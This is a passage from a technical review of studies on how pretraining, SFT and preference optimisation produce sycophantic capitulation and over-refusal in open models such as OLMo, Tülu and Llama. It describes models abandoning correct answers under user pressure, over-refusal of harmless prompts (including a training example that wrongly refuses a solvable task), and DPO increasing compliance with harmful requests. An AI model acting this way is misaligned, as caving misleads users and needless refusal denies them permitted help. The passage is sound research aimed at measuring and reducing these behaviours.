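In the capitulation test, the user replied to each correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models usually kept their answers, even on questions where their lead was small, though Qwen2.5 gave in more often on the two fifths of questions where it was least certain. The released models dropped more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. The base version of OLMo 2 stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so this comparison uses the other three base models.

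SFT alone is enough to produce capitulation, and preference optimisation can then raise or lower the rate. In Tülu 3, the rate was highest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, the rate rose during SFT, DPO and the final stage.

When the user's reply named a wrong answer, the post-trained models accepted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, it flipped only 12% to 52% of their correct answers. OLMo 2 gave up all of its most certain answers at every post-trained stage, whereas Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter. Yao and colleagues argue that a model that gives up firm and weak answers equally often is complying with the user rather than updating on evidence. That fits most of their models when the user names an alternative, but not when the user only expresses doubt, because the models are then somewhat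 less likely to give up the answers they are more certain of.

### Firmness in 56 models

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) applies the same idea to a larger set of models. They tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with one true and one plausible false option. They kept only questions on which a model preferred the true option without pressure and had also given the right answer at least once in its own words.

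Under pressure on identical questions, base models abandoned the true answer in 23.3% of cases and their instruction-tuned versions in 16.3%. The true answer's lead before pressure was larger in the tuned models, by a median of 10.75 log-odds units. Pressure also shifted the tuned models' log-odds more, but their leads varied almost four times as much as the base models', so all their measurements were on a larger scale. After correcting for this, De Marez and colleagues found no reliable difference in how strongly pressure moved the two kinds of model. This suggests that some of the growth in influence that Yao and colleagues measured may also be a change of scale.

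Instruction tuning reduced the flip rate under the most effective kind of pressure in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. In the smallest models, tuning increased the lead only modestly and made them more susceptible to pressure. SmolLM3 is in this size range, so its results may not hold for larger models.

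The benefit also depended on the kind of pressure. Flips fell by 9.1 percentage points when the user stated a belief, by 6.3 when the prompt cited another person or a majority, and by 0.7 when the user offered a bribe for the wrong answer. With bribes, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had flipped, but flipped 301 that the base models had kept. Statements that endorsed no answer, such as a user's claim to be a professor, flipped fewer than 1% of answers.

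The comparison covers only the two ends of training, so it doesn't separate SFT from preference optimisation. It also covers only deference, because all the pressure comes before the model answers. The 28,704 paired observations come from just 87 questions, so the results may depend on that small sample.

### Why the results clash

These studies appear to disagree about whether base models capitulate.

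| Test | User's message | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, Yang and colleagues | Names a wrong answer, before the question or after the reply | 59–78% | 43–68% |
| Second turn, Yao and colleagues | Doubts the answer without naming another | Mostly 20% or less | Over 50% on the least certain answers, 6–52% on the most certain |
| Second turn, Yao and colleagues | Names a wrong answer | About half in Llama 3.1, near zero on Mistral's most certain answers | 61–100% |

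Much of the difference comes from whether the user names an alternative answer. Both studies tested the Llama 3.1 base model. In Yao and colleagues' test, it switched about half the time when the user named a wrong answer. It scored 59% on SycEval, where every challenge names one. When the user expressed doubt without naming an alternative, it mostly kept its answers.

The prompt format probably contributes too. For base models, the SycEval prompt ends with "Revised Answer:" after an objection, which is naturally followed by a new answer. The post-trained models saw an ordinary chat message instead. When Yao and colleagues ran base models with a chat template, their leads and pushes usually changed little, so the template alone is unlikely to explain why post-trained models capitulate. However, that result doesn't show how much a label like "Revised Answer:" affects base models.

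The studies' results also differ on what post-training does when the user names a wrong answer, mainly on maths questions. Scores fall in SycEval and rise in Yao and colleagues' test, but SycEval scores on the medical questions also rise during SFT. On maths, SycEval lets a model write out a solution, while Yao and colleagues record only a letter.

Errors by the judge matter less for this disagreement than for others and are unlikely to be its main cause. SycEval uses a language model to judge whether free-text answers are correct, and the researchers had to remove invented questions from the end of some base-model outputs. Yao and colleagues' method needs no judge, yet both methods found a high rate of sycophancy in the Llama 3.1 base model when the user named a wrong answer.

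Results for bare doubt also conflict. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters dropped about half their answers under a bare challenge. Yao and colleagues tested larger models in conversation. The size difference may matter, but nobody has compared the two sizes with the same prompts.

The results for OLMo 3 also conflict. DPO raised its SycEval score by only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%, whereas *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that capitulation nearly tripled at that stage. The high starting point explains part of the difference, since a score of 60.5% can't triple. It doesn't explain all of it, because the rise is also small in log-odds, at 0.14, while a rise from 10% to 30%, for example, would be 1.35.

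SycEval may also understate the effect. DPO raised OLMo 3's score by 6.6 points on maths and lowered it by 4.5 on medicine, and these changes partly cancel. Half of the challenges come before the question, and if DPO affects only capitulation, including them would reduce the measured effect further. Separate scores for the two halves would test this.

### Assistant text in the training data

Web text collected since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 contains many conversations with AI assistants. A base model trained on this text may learn sycophantic replies and reproduce them when a prompt looks like a chat. A behaviour already present at the end of pretraining could therefore still originate in the preference optimisation of a different model.

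This can't fully explain agreement with opinions, because Perez et al. and Wei et al. found it in models trained before ChatGPT existed. Perez et al. suggest a simpler source, which is that internet discussions often take place between people with similar views, so text that states an opinion tends to be followed by text that shares it.

Assistant text in the training data also did not make the base models in Yao and colleagues' study give in readily when a user merely expressed doubt. The three models that the researchers could test in conversation were all released in 2024 and received the questions in a chat template. A proper test would compare base models trained on the same text with and without AI conversations, which none of these studies did.

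Yang and colleagues point out that much of the SFT data for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from larger models that had already been through preference optimisation. Their results suggest that preference optimisation of these three models added little sycophancy, but the three may still have inherited sycophancy from the larger models' preference optimisation through the SFT data. As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a separate dataset of human preferences on the sycophancy direction, and it scored lower than the models' own SFT data. But people wrote the responses in that dataset, so the check can't show how much sycophancy AI-written responses pass on.

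### Refusal

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane et al., 2024) reports that base models refused some harmful requests presented in a chat format, though less often than chat models did. This doesn't contradict the OLMo 3 result, because the Python question that its base version never refused was harmless.

Even a small tendency to refuse in the base model can affect how often it refuses after later training. Suppose a base model refuses 5% of harmful requests and SFT raises the log-odds of refusing by 5. The refusal rate then rises to 89%. If the base model refuses only 0.1% of them, the same change raises the rate to 13%. If we measured refusal only after SFT, the second training run would look much weaker, although both raised the log-odds by the same amount.

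The stage-by-stage studies of sycophancy do not show when refusal appears. SycEval groups refusals with off-topic answers and never counts them as a change from right to wrong, and the opinion test discards answers that take no clear side. A model that learned to decline such questions could therefore look the same as one that answered them independently. To trace refusal across training stages, researchers would need to give each checkpoint both harmful and harmless requests and record refusals separately from incoherent output.

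The training data partly show where refusals enter. In one example in OLMo 3's SFT data, a user asks for the third-largest number in a list of five. The response apologises and explains that the available tools can only find the kth smallest number and do some unrelated tasks. But the third-largest of five numbers is also the third-smallest, so the tool would have worked. SFT raises the probability of this refusal just as it would for a justified one.

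## Controlled experiments: what makes a model more sycophantic

Retraining can separate the effects of data and objective, which comparing released checkpoints can't do. A researcher starts two runs from the same checkpoint and changes only one factor, such as which model wrote the responses, while keeping the prompts, objective and other settings the same. If the resulting models differ more than repeated runs of the same setup normally do, that factor caused the difference. The result may not hold for other starting checkpoints or settings.

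### Changing who wrote the responses

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on OLMo 3 7B. They measured capitulation on 1,000 questions that every model in the study initially answered correctly, taken from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that research proves the answer wrong, without naming another option. The model dropped its correct answer in 12.5% of cases after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

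After DPO, one wording of the objection never changed an answer and another changed 92% of them. When the user named a wrong option, the SFT version already gave in 97.5% of the time, so DPO could hardly increase the rate. This helps explain why SycEval, in which every challenge names a wrong answer, showed only a small rise in sycophancy in OLMo 3 at the same stage.

OLMo 3's preference data consist mainly of two halves with about 125,000 pairs each. In the first, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The second follows a recipe called delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one, so that the student can learn from the difference in quality. OLMo 3's developers used Qwen3-32B as the strong teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as the weak one. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on each half separately,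 the judged half raised capitulation to 21.1% and the delta-learning half raised it to 38.1%. (The text of the paper gives 35% for the second figure.)

They then kept the delta-learning prompts and had other pairs of teachers write the responses. Across 15 students, the log ratio of the two teachers' capitulation rates predicted the student's rate fairly well ($R^2 = 0.76$). Reversing the original labels, so that the student learned to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's responses, reduced capitulation to 0.6%.

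| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Teachers' capitulation rates | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |

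The first two rows are strong evidence that the source of the responses matters, because the two students were trained on the same text with opposite labels. But the reversed student's accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 56.3% after SFT to 39.3%, partly because it copied its teacher's long-winded style and ran out of space before answering. It still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong option, so the reversed labels did not make it generally resistant to pressure.

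It is less clear that the teachers' sycophancy is the property that matters. Larger teachers are usually both better and more sycophantic, so most pairs can't separate the effect of sycophancy from that of size or quality. The last four rows of the table come from the two pairs in which the larger teacher gives in less often, and their results conflict. With the OLMo 2 models, the student became more sycophantic when the smaller, more sycophantic teacher wrote the chosen responses. With Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, the student became more sycophantic when the larger, slightly less sycophantic teacher wrote them.

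The correlation also depends heavily on one teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, whose very low rate produces all the extreme ratios. Among students of other teachers, the published rates give an $R^2$ of only about 0.2. The experiments also don't rule out that students of stronger teachers give in more often because they learned to follow instructions better, since several of the objections are instructions, such as "Correct yourself immediately".

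Results from a second pipeline, Tülu 3, support the broader claim that preference optimisation can make the same model more or less sycophantic depending on which models wrote the responses. Tülu 3's own preference data contained responses from a large pool of models, judged by GPT, and DPO on these data reduced capitulation from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. DPO on the new data, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, raised capitulation to 27.0%.

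### How a student can learn a difference that no pair shows

DPO's implicit reward offers a partial explanation. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the chosen teacher writes response $y$ to a prompt, and $p_R(y)$ the same for the rejected teacher. Suppose we see two responses without their labels. The probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

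This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward $\log(p_C/p_R)$. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore high for responses that are typical of the chosen teacher and unusual for the rejected one, whether or not they are good. In the ideal case, DPO gives the student the distribution

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ has its usual meaning in DPO, so a large value keeps the student close to the reference model.

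The formula explains how a student can end up more sycophantic than either teacher. Suppose the training data included conversations in which users object, and treat giving in as a single yes-or-no response. Qwen3-32B's odds of giving in are about 26 times those of Qwen3-0.6B. With $\beta = 1$, DPO would multiply the student's odds by 26, raising its rate of giving in from 12.5% to 79%. Reversed labels would divide the odds by 26, lowering the rate to 0.5%. The actual rates were 38.1% with the original labels and 0.6% with reversed labels. The 38.1% rate is well below the 79% in this illustration, but it is almost three times the rate of the more sycophantic teacher, so simple copying could not explain it.

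But the training data contain almost no such conversations, so the derivation needs an assumption to go further. Blank and colleagues assume that the ratio between the teachers' probabilities for ordinary responses is approximately the ratio of their capitulation rates. This could hold if the features that distinguish the strong teacher's ordinary responses also make a model give in to objections. Each pair would then slightly strengthen those features in the student, and the effect would carry over to conversations with objections because the student uses the same weights there. Nobody has identified such features in these experiments.

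If the contrast between the teachers matters, training on the chosen responses alone should have a smaller effect. Blank and colleagues tested this with OLMo 3's full preference dataset.

| Training from the same SFT checkpoint | Capitulation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |
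| ORPO | 44.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% |

The last six methods are alternatives to DPO that also learn from both good and bad responses. All six produced at least as much capitulation as DPO, while SFT produced less than half of DPO's increase. SimPO and ORPO use no reference model, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact form of DPO's implicit reward.

Some of these rates are less reliable than others. The APO-Down model reproduced only 55% of its correct first answers in this test and often failed to give a readable answer after the objection. The IPO model's second answers were also unreadable 27% of the time, while ORPO had almost no such failures. The SFT run used a learning rate five times that of DPO, so the two runs differ in more than their objective, although a higher learning rate would normally make SFT's effect larger.

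### Looking for the responsible examples

Blank and colleagues found little evidence for the simplest explanation, that OLMo 3's preference data contain some plainly sycophantic conversations. Only 4% of the preference examples have more than one turn. The researchers searched these for phrases that users might use to correct a model, which left 257 candidates, and a language model classified 11 of them as concerning facts. In those 11, the user mostly asked the model to add or update information. Both responses complied, and the chosen one was better.

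A more serious objection is that the model could have learned a general tendency to agree from single messages. The covariance result shows how optimisation would amplify this tendency if the reward favoured agreement. Blank and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 score nearly 260,000 pairs of responses for how far each response endorsed the user's stance, without telling it which response was chosen.

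| User's stance | Pairs in which only one response agrees | Agreeing response was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Unverifiable | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |
| All pairs with a stance | 9,895 | 34.3% |

The preference data thus strongly favour correcting false beliefs. The agreeing response loses about two thirds of these comparisons, so even a student that could recognise agreement but not truth would learn to agree less. This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but it doesn't rule out every kind of deference, because the judge looked at the user's last message and the response to it, and would not count a habit of carrying out instructions as endorsing a stance. The paper also reports no separate figures for the delta-learning half, which caused most of the rise.

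Researchers can also search for examples that influenced a behaviour without looking sycophantic. This is the aim of training-data attribution. Influence functions, a classic method, estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

$$I(d, t) = -\,\nabla_\theta L_t^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_d$$

Here $L_d$ is the loss on training example $d$, $L_t$ is the loss on the test example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. If the test example shows a model giving in, a negative value means that more weight on $d$ would make that response more probable. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) points out that the calculation takes a lot of compute and assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Methods that need less compute drop $H$ and use the similarity between the gradients of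 $L_d$ and $L_t$, as in the kernel analysis of how one update affects another prompt. A more direct method trains thousands of models on different subsets of the data, but this takes too much compute to be practical for large models.

Xiao and Aranguri compare activations instead of gradients. For each preference pair, they subtract the average activation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. For each test prompt, they likewise subtract the average activation of the pre-DPO response from that of the post-DPO response, then average these differences into one vector for the behaviour. They treat the preference pairs whose vectors are closest in direction to this one as the suspected causes of the behaviour.

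They tested the method on OLMo 2, which DPO had made more willing to comply with certain harmful requests. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of about 378,000 and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78%. In some of these pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so in this case individual examples did show the problem.

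The same approach failed for capitulation. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 pairs and found little change. They conclude that the signal is spread across the dataset. Their experiment on dataset size supports this:

| Randomly chosen delta-learning pairs | Capitulation rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
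| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All (about 125,000) | 38.1% |

Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had come from the delta-learning half, about 65,000 would have remained, and a random sample of that size is enough to produce a rate near 30%. Removing pairs could therefore have worked only if a minority of them contributed most of the signal and the ranking had identified that minority.

The failed filter alone is weaker evidence, because the ranking may have been poor. Blank and colleagues used the DPO model to compute the activations of the later responses, whereas Xiao and Aranguri used the starting checkpoint for both responses and found that this worked better.

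Blank and colleagues also tried logit-linear selection, which looks for pairs that push a model towards the behaviour described in a system prompt. They used a prompt that told the model to yield to social pressure. For each response, they measured how much this prompt raised the log-probability, and gave each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)}{\ell_w + \ell_l}, \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid s, x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

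Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses to the prompt $x$, $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are their lengths, and $s$ is the system prompt. They then trained students on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs with the highest weights and compared them with students trained on 25,000 random ones. With the training settings from the method's original paper, the selected pairs increased capitulation by under 3 percentage points more than the random pairs did. With OLMo 3's settings, there was no difference. On another preference dataset, built without delta learning, the selected pairs made the student clearly more sycophantic, so the method can find pairs that increase sycophancy where they exist.

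Together, these results make it unlikely that a small set of bad examples caused the rise in sycophancy in OLMo 3. The training objective and the source of the responses mattered more than the content of any one pair. A reviewer who read the pairs individually could reasonably have approved nearly all of them.

### Changing what a judge rewards

The delta-learning data favored one teacher's habits by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when developers describe a desirable quality in words and a language model scores responses for it. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on about 31,000 prompts. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 5 using a rubric.

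The rubrics covered 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, one run used a rubric that emphasised it and another used a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasising rubrics inappropriately agreed with users on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for training with a neutral judge. The gap between the emphasising and opposite rubrics averaged 2.95 percentage points and was positive for all 20 values. It grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and was still increasing when training ended.

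This is good evidence that changing the rubric can change sycophancy, but little evidence of how often well-meant rubrics cause harm, because the researchers started with about 3,600 values and selected ones that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from instructions that did not mention sycophancy, yet many of them openly reward agreement, which makes it surprising that the effect was so small. The social harmony rubric favours responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the user compliance rubric penalises any response that corrects the user's claims.

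The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values. Emphasising some, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as realistic expectations or clinical precision, reduced it. This fits the covariance result, since optimising a value should increase sycophancy only if the judge tends to score agreeing responses higher.

The increase is much smaller than the one Blank and colleagues found, but we can't conclude that an explicit preference for agreement matters less than an accidental one. The two experiments used different models, training methods and measures of sycophancy. One of them also started with a model that already agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time. A fair comparison would train copies of the same checkpoint separately on each kind of signal and give both models the same test.

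### Training for warmth

SFT on warmer responses can also make a model more sycophantic, without preference data or reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models on these conversations, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. The dataset had 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

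On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors than the originals. When the user stated a false belief, the difference was 11 points. Most of this increase is a general loss of accuracy, and about 3.6 points come from the user's mistaken belief. The difference was also larger when users said they were sad.

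Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning itself was responsible by training three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models kept most of their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a general loss of ability or of safety training is an unlikely explanation.

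The control can't show that warmth alone caused the errors, because the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth. A warm rewrite may soften a correction or leave out a qualification, and SFT would teach the model to do the same. Using a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm produced a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. A prompt changes no weights, so some of the link between warmth and agreement must exist before fine-tuning, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. SFT may have strengthened an association the models already had.

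### Data designed to reduce sycophancy

An early remedy, like the accidental effect in OLMo 3, relied on a pattern across many examples. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned 17 public language datasets into true and false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added a fictional user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, independently of whether it was true. The target answer depended only on whether the claim was true, so the user's opinion did not help predict it.

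In many of these examples, the user is right and the target answer agrees with them. On its own, such an example could just as well teach the model to agree with users. Only the dataset as a whole shows that the answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

Wei and colleagues mixed the new data with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and trained four sizes of Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned Google model, for 1,000 steps. On questions about politics and philosophy and on surveys of language researchers, the models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often, although the new data contained no such questions. The three larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Every sum in that test was false, so a model that had only learned to disagree would score as well as one that checked the sum.

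The method worked only with claims that the model could already judge correctly without the user's opinion. If the model can't tell whether claims are true, the training targets are effectively random, and it may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the claims that each model got wrong. Without this filtering, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the sums. Even after filtering, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, always agreed with the false sums, possibly because many of its correct answers had been lucky guesses.

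Yang and colleagues trace much of the sycophancy in open models to pretraining and SFT, and they recommend curating the data at every stage. In the OLMo 3 experiments, filtering individual preference pairs had little effect, which suggests that curation has to include the choice of teacher models. Blank and colleagues propose choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge select responses from a large pool of models, as Tülu 3's developers did.

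Matching the teachers' sycophancy may be difficult under delta learning, because one teacher must be clearly better than the other, and better models often give in more. The OLMo 2 teachers are an exception. When the 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, the student's capitulation rate stayed at 11.9%, and its MMLU accuracy matched that of the student trained with the original Qwen teachers. MMLU covers only a small part of what preference training is meant to improve, so a developer would still need to check whether the student had become worse in other ways.

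## Controlled experiments: what makes a model refuse

Refusals are visible in the training data, unlike the cause of OLMo 3's capitulation, so researchers can edit the refusals, retrain the model and see what changes. These experiments show that over-refusal depends partly on the wording of the training responses.

### The usual recipe

Developers typically pair harmful prompts with responses that decline, then mix these pairs with ordinary instructions so that the model doesn't learn to decline everything. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* writes the objective as

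$$L = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell\big(x_i^{\mathrm{harm}},\, y_i^{\mathrm{refuse}}\big) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell\big(x_j^{\mathrm{benign}},\, y_j^{\mathrm{answer}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the refusals. Preference optimisation can follow, using pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer to the same prompt.

Kim and Kim found that 1,922 of the 2,163 responses in a publicly available safety dataset open with a stock refusal and then explain it.

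### What the prompts leave open

The training data show which prompts the model should refuse but not which part of a prompt is the reason. One harmful prompt in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* is a request for help with a fake testimonial video. The deception, the making of a video and the words "Can you help me" all come before the same refusal. The model can lower its loss by linking refusal to any feature that is common in the harmful prompts and rare in the ordinary ones. If no ordinary instruction mentions filing cabinets, training does not penalize the model for refusing every question about them.

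To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training prompts and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally. They used a version of Llama 3 from which other developers had largely removed refusals. It refused 4% of the cleaned prompts before safety training and 71% after training on refusals and ordinary instructions. It still refused 45% of loose paraphrases, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office.

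The choice of harmless examples mattered more than their number. The model refused 96% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, when its training data included about 22,000 ordinary instructions, but only 1% when the data instead included 248 harmless prompts derived from the harmful ones. On the hard part of OR-Bench, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%. However, the share of harmful prompts the model failed to refuse in one benchmark rose from 1% to 8%. A model that refuses nearly every maths problem is an extreme case, so the same change would probably help a more typical model less.

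### Changing only the form of the refusal

Kim and Kim kept the harmful prompts fixed and varied the responses. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts. A larger language model rewrote each refusal in several forms, changing the rest of the wording as little as possible. Some versions moved the refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") to the middle or end, and others removed either the statement or the rationale for the refusal.

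They also varied how specific the rationale was. For a prompt about making counterfeit money, the generic version calls "this kind of behavior" illegal, while the specific version names counterfeiting.

The table gives the share of safe XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Form of the training refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 61% | 51% | 56% | 63% |
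| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 42% | 43% | 44% | 39% |
| Rationale, then statement | 40% | 40% | 46% | 39% |
| Statement only | 52% | 44% | 50% | 69% |
| Rationale only | 29% | 25% | 32% | 35% |
| Generic rationale only | 34% | 31% | 40% | 40% |
| Specific rationale only | 20% | 17% | 28% | 28% |

These rates are high partly because the judge counted a response as a refusal if it only partly answered or gave off-target warnings. The judge's labels closely matched those of human annotators.

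The models still refused nearly all harmful prompts. On two benchmarks of direct harmful requests, they refused 97% to 100% after training on the usual form, 94% to 100% after training on rationales alone, and 92% to 98% after training on specific rationales. Training on rationales may therefore make models slightly less safe, especially with specific rationales, but this effect is much smaller than the drop in over-refusal.

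Models trained with rationales cut to one sentence, about as long as the refusal statements, still refused far fewer harmless prompts than models trained on statements alone, so length doesn't explain the difference. The pattern also held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Much of the harm seems to come from repeating the same opening, whatever its wording. When Kim and Kim began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", Llama's false refusals on XSTest rose from 29% to 56%, almost as high as with the apology. The phrase occurred only after harmful prompts, not with ordinary instructions. Replacing the apology with 15 different refusal statements lowered the rate to 45%.

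A likely reason is that a fixed opening gives all the harmful prompts the same first target tokens. Each update raises the same few logits, so the increases add up and spread to prompts with similar gradients. A specific rationale begins differently for each request, so the model has to use the prompt's content to predict the first tokens. This explanation fits the results, but Kim and Kim did not measure the gradients.

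They tested whether a refusal statement can become tied to a single word. They trained five models on rationales, choosing one word for each model and adding the statement only where the prompt contained that word, which was about 51 prompts per model. The "shoot" model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", while the other models answered 88% to 90%. The effect was also clear for "drug" and "steal". For "money" and "kill", the model trained on that word answered only two or three fewer of the 50 test prompts than the next lowest model.

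All the harmful prompts in this experiment called for refusal, so only the chosen word consistently predicted which responses should include the statement. The result shows that a network can learn to link a stock phrase to a word when nothing else predicts the phrase. In ordinary safety data, harmful intent also predicts the phrase, so the network could learn to use the word, the intent, or both.

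Evidence from models trained on the usual data also suggests that refusal depends on surface words. Kim and Kim blanked out one word of a prompt at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. In the model trained on statements and rationales, the most influential word was an alarming one in 48 of 79 safe XSTest prompts. This never happened in the model trained on rationales alone. The test shows which words affected the output but not what the network computed from them.

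Part of the effect doesn't require any training beyond pretraining. When Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in the base Llama model's prompt, the model refused 48% of the safe XSTest prompts if the example refusals included both a refusal statement and a rationale, and 19% if they included only a rationale. Pretraining had apparently taught the model to continue a pattern of stock refusals too readily.

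### Explaining before refusing

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, kept the stock refusal but put a rationale before it. Their loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{TBR}} = -\sum_{\mathrm{safety}} \log P(r, y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{\mathrm{general}} \log P(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the rationale and $y$ the response. The first term splits into $\log P(r \mid x) + \log P(y \mid x, r)$, so the model learns to produce the refusal only after it has written something about the request. The baseline loss leaves out $r$.

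Researchers fine-tuned 15 base models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful prompts. Either the base model itself or GPT-4 wrote the rationales.

| Rationale before the refusal | Safe XSTest prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 49% |
| Written by the base model | 15% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 9% | 35% |

The figures are averages over the 15 models. False refusals on XSTest fell most in Llama-2-70B, from 36% to 4% with GPT-4's rationales. Compliance with harmful XSTest prompts rose by at most three percentage points in any model.

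The effect also grew as the share of refusals with a rationale increased. Without rationales, Llama-2-7B refused to explain how to kill a Python process. When half the refusals included a rationale, it gave a muddled answer that began by advising against killing the process. When all of them did, it first noted that the question was about programming and then answered it.

Si and colleagues attribute the improvement to reflection. But their method also moves the stock phrase away from the start of the response, and in Kim and Kim's experiment that change alone lowered Llama's false refusals from 61% to 40%. The rationale could help because the model reasons from it, because it delays the decision, or because it makes the training response depend more on the request. These experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They also cover only SFT, and the results might differ for preference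 optimisation.

### Why changing the first tokens is enough

A stock opening also affects how far into a response safety training reaches. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions by measuring the KL divergence between each pair's predictions at every token of 330 harmful answers. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Even after all of their developers' post-training, the chat models' predictions in the middle of a harmful answer stayed close to those of the base models.

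Qi and colleagues also found that base models can already complete a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful responses to 69% of harmful prompts. When the researchers started the model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85% to 1%. The models had learned in pretraining that a refusal usually follows such an opening.

The next-token loss shows why training can exploit this. For a refusal with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the loss is

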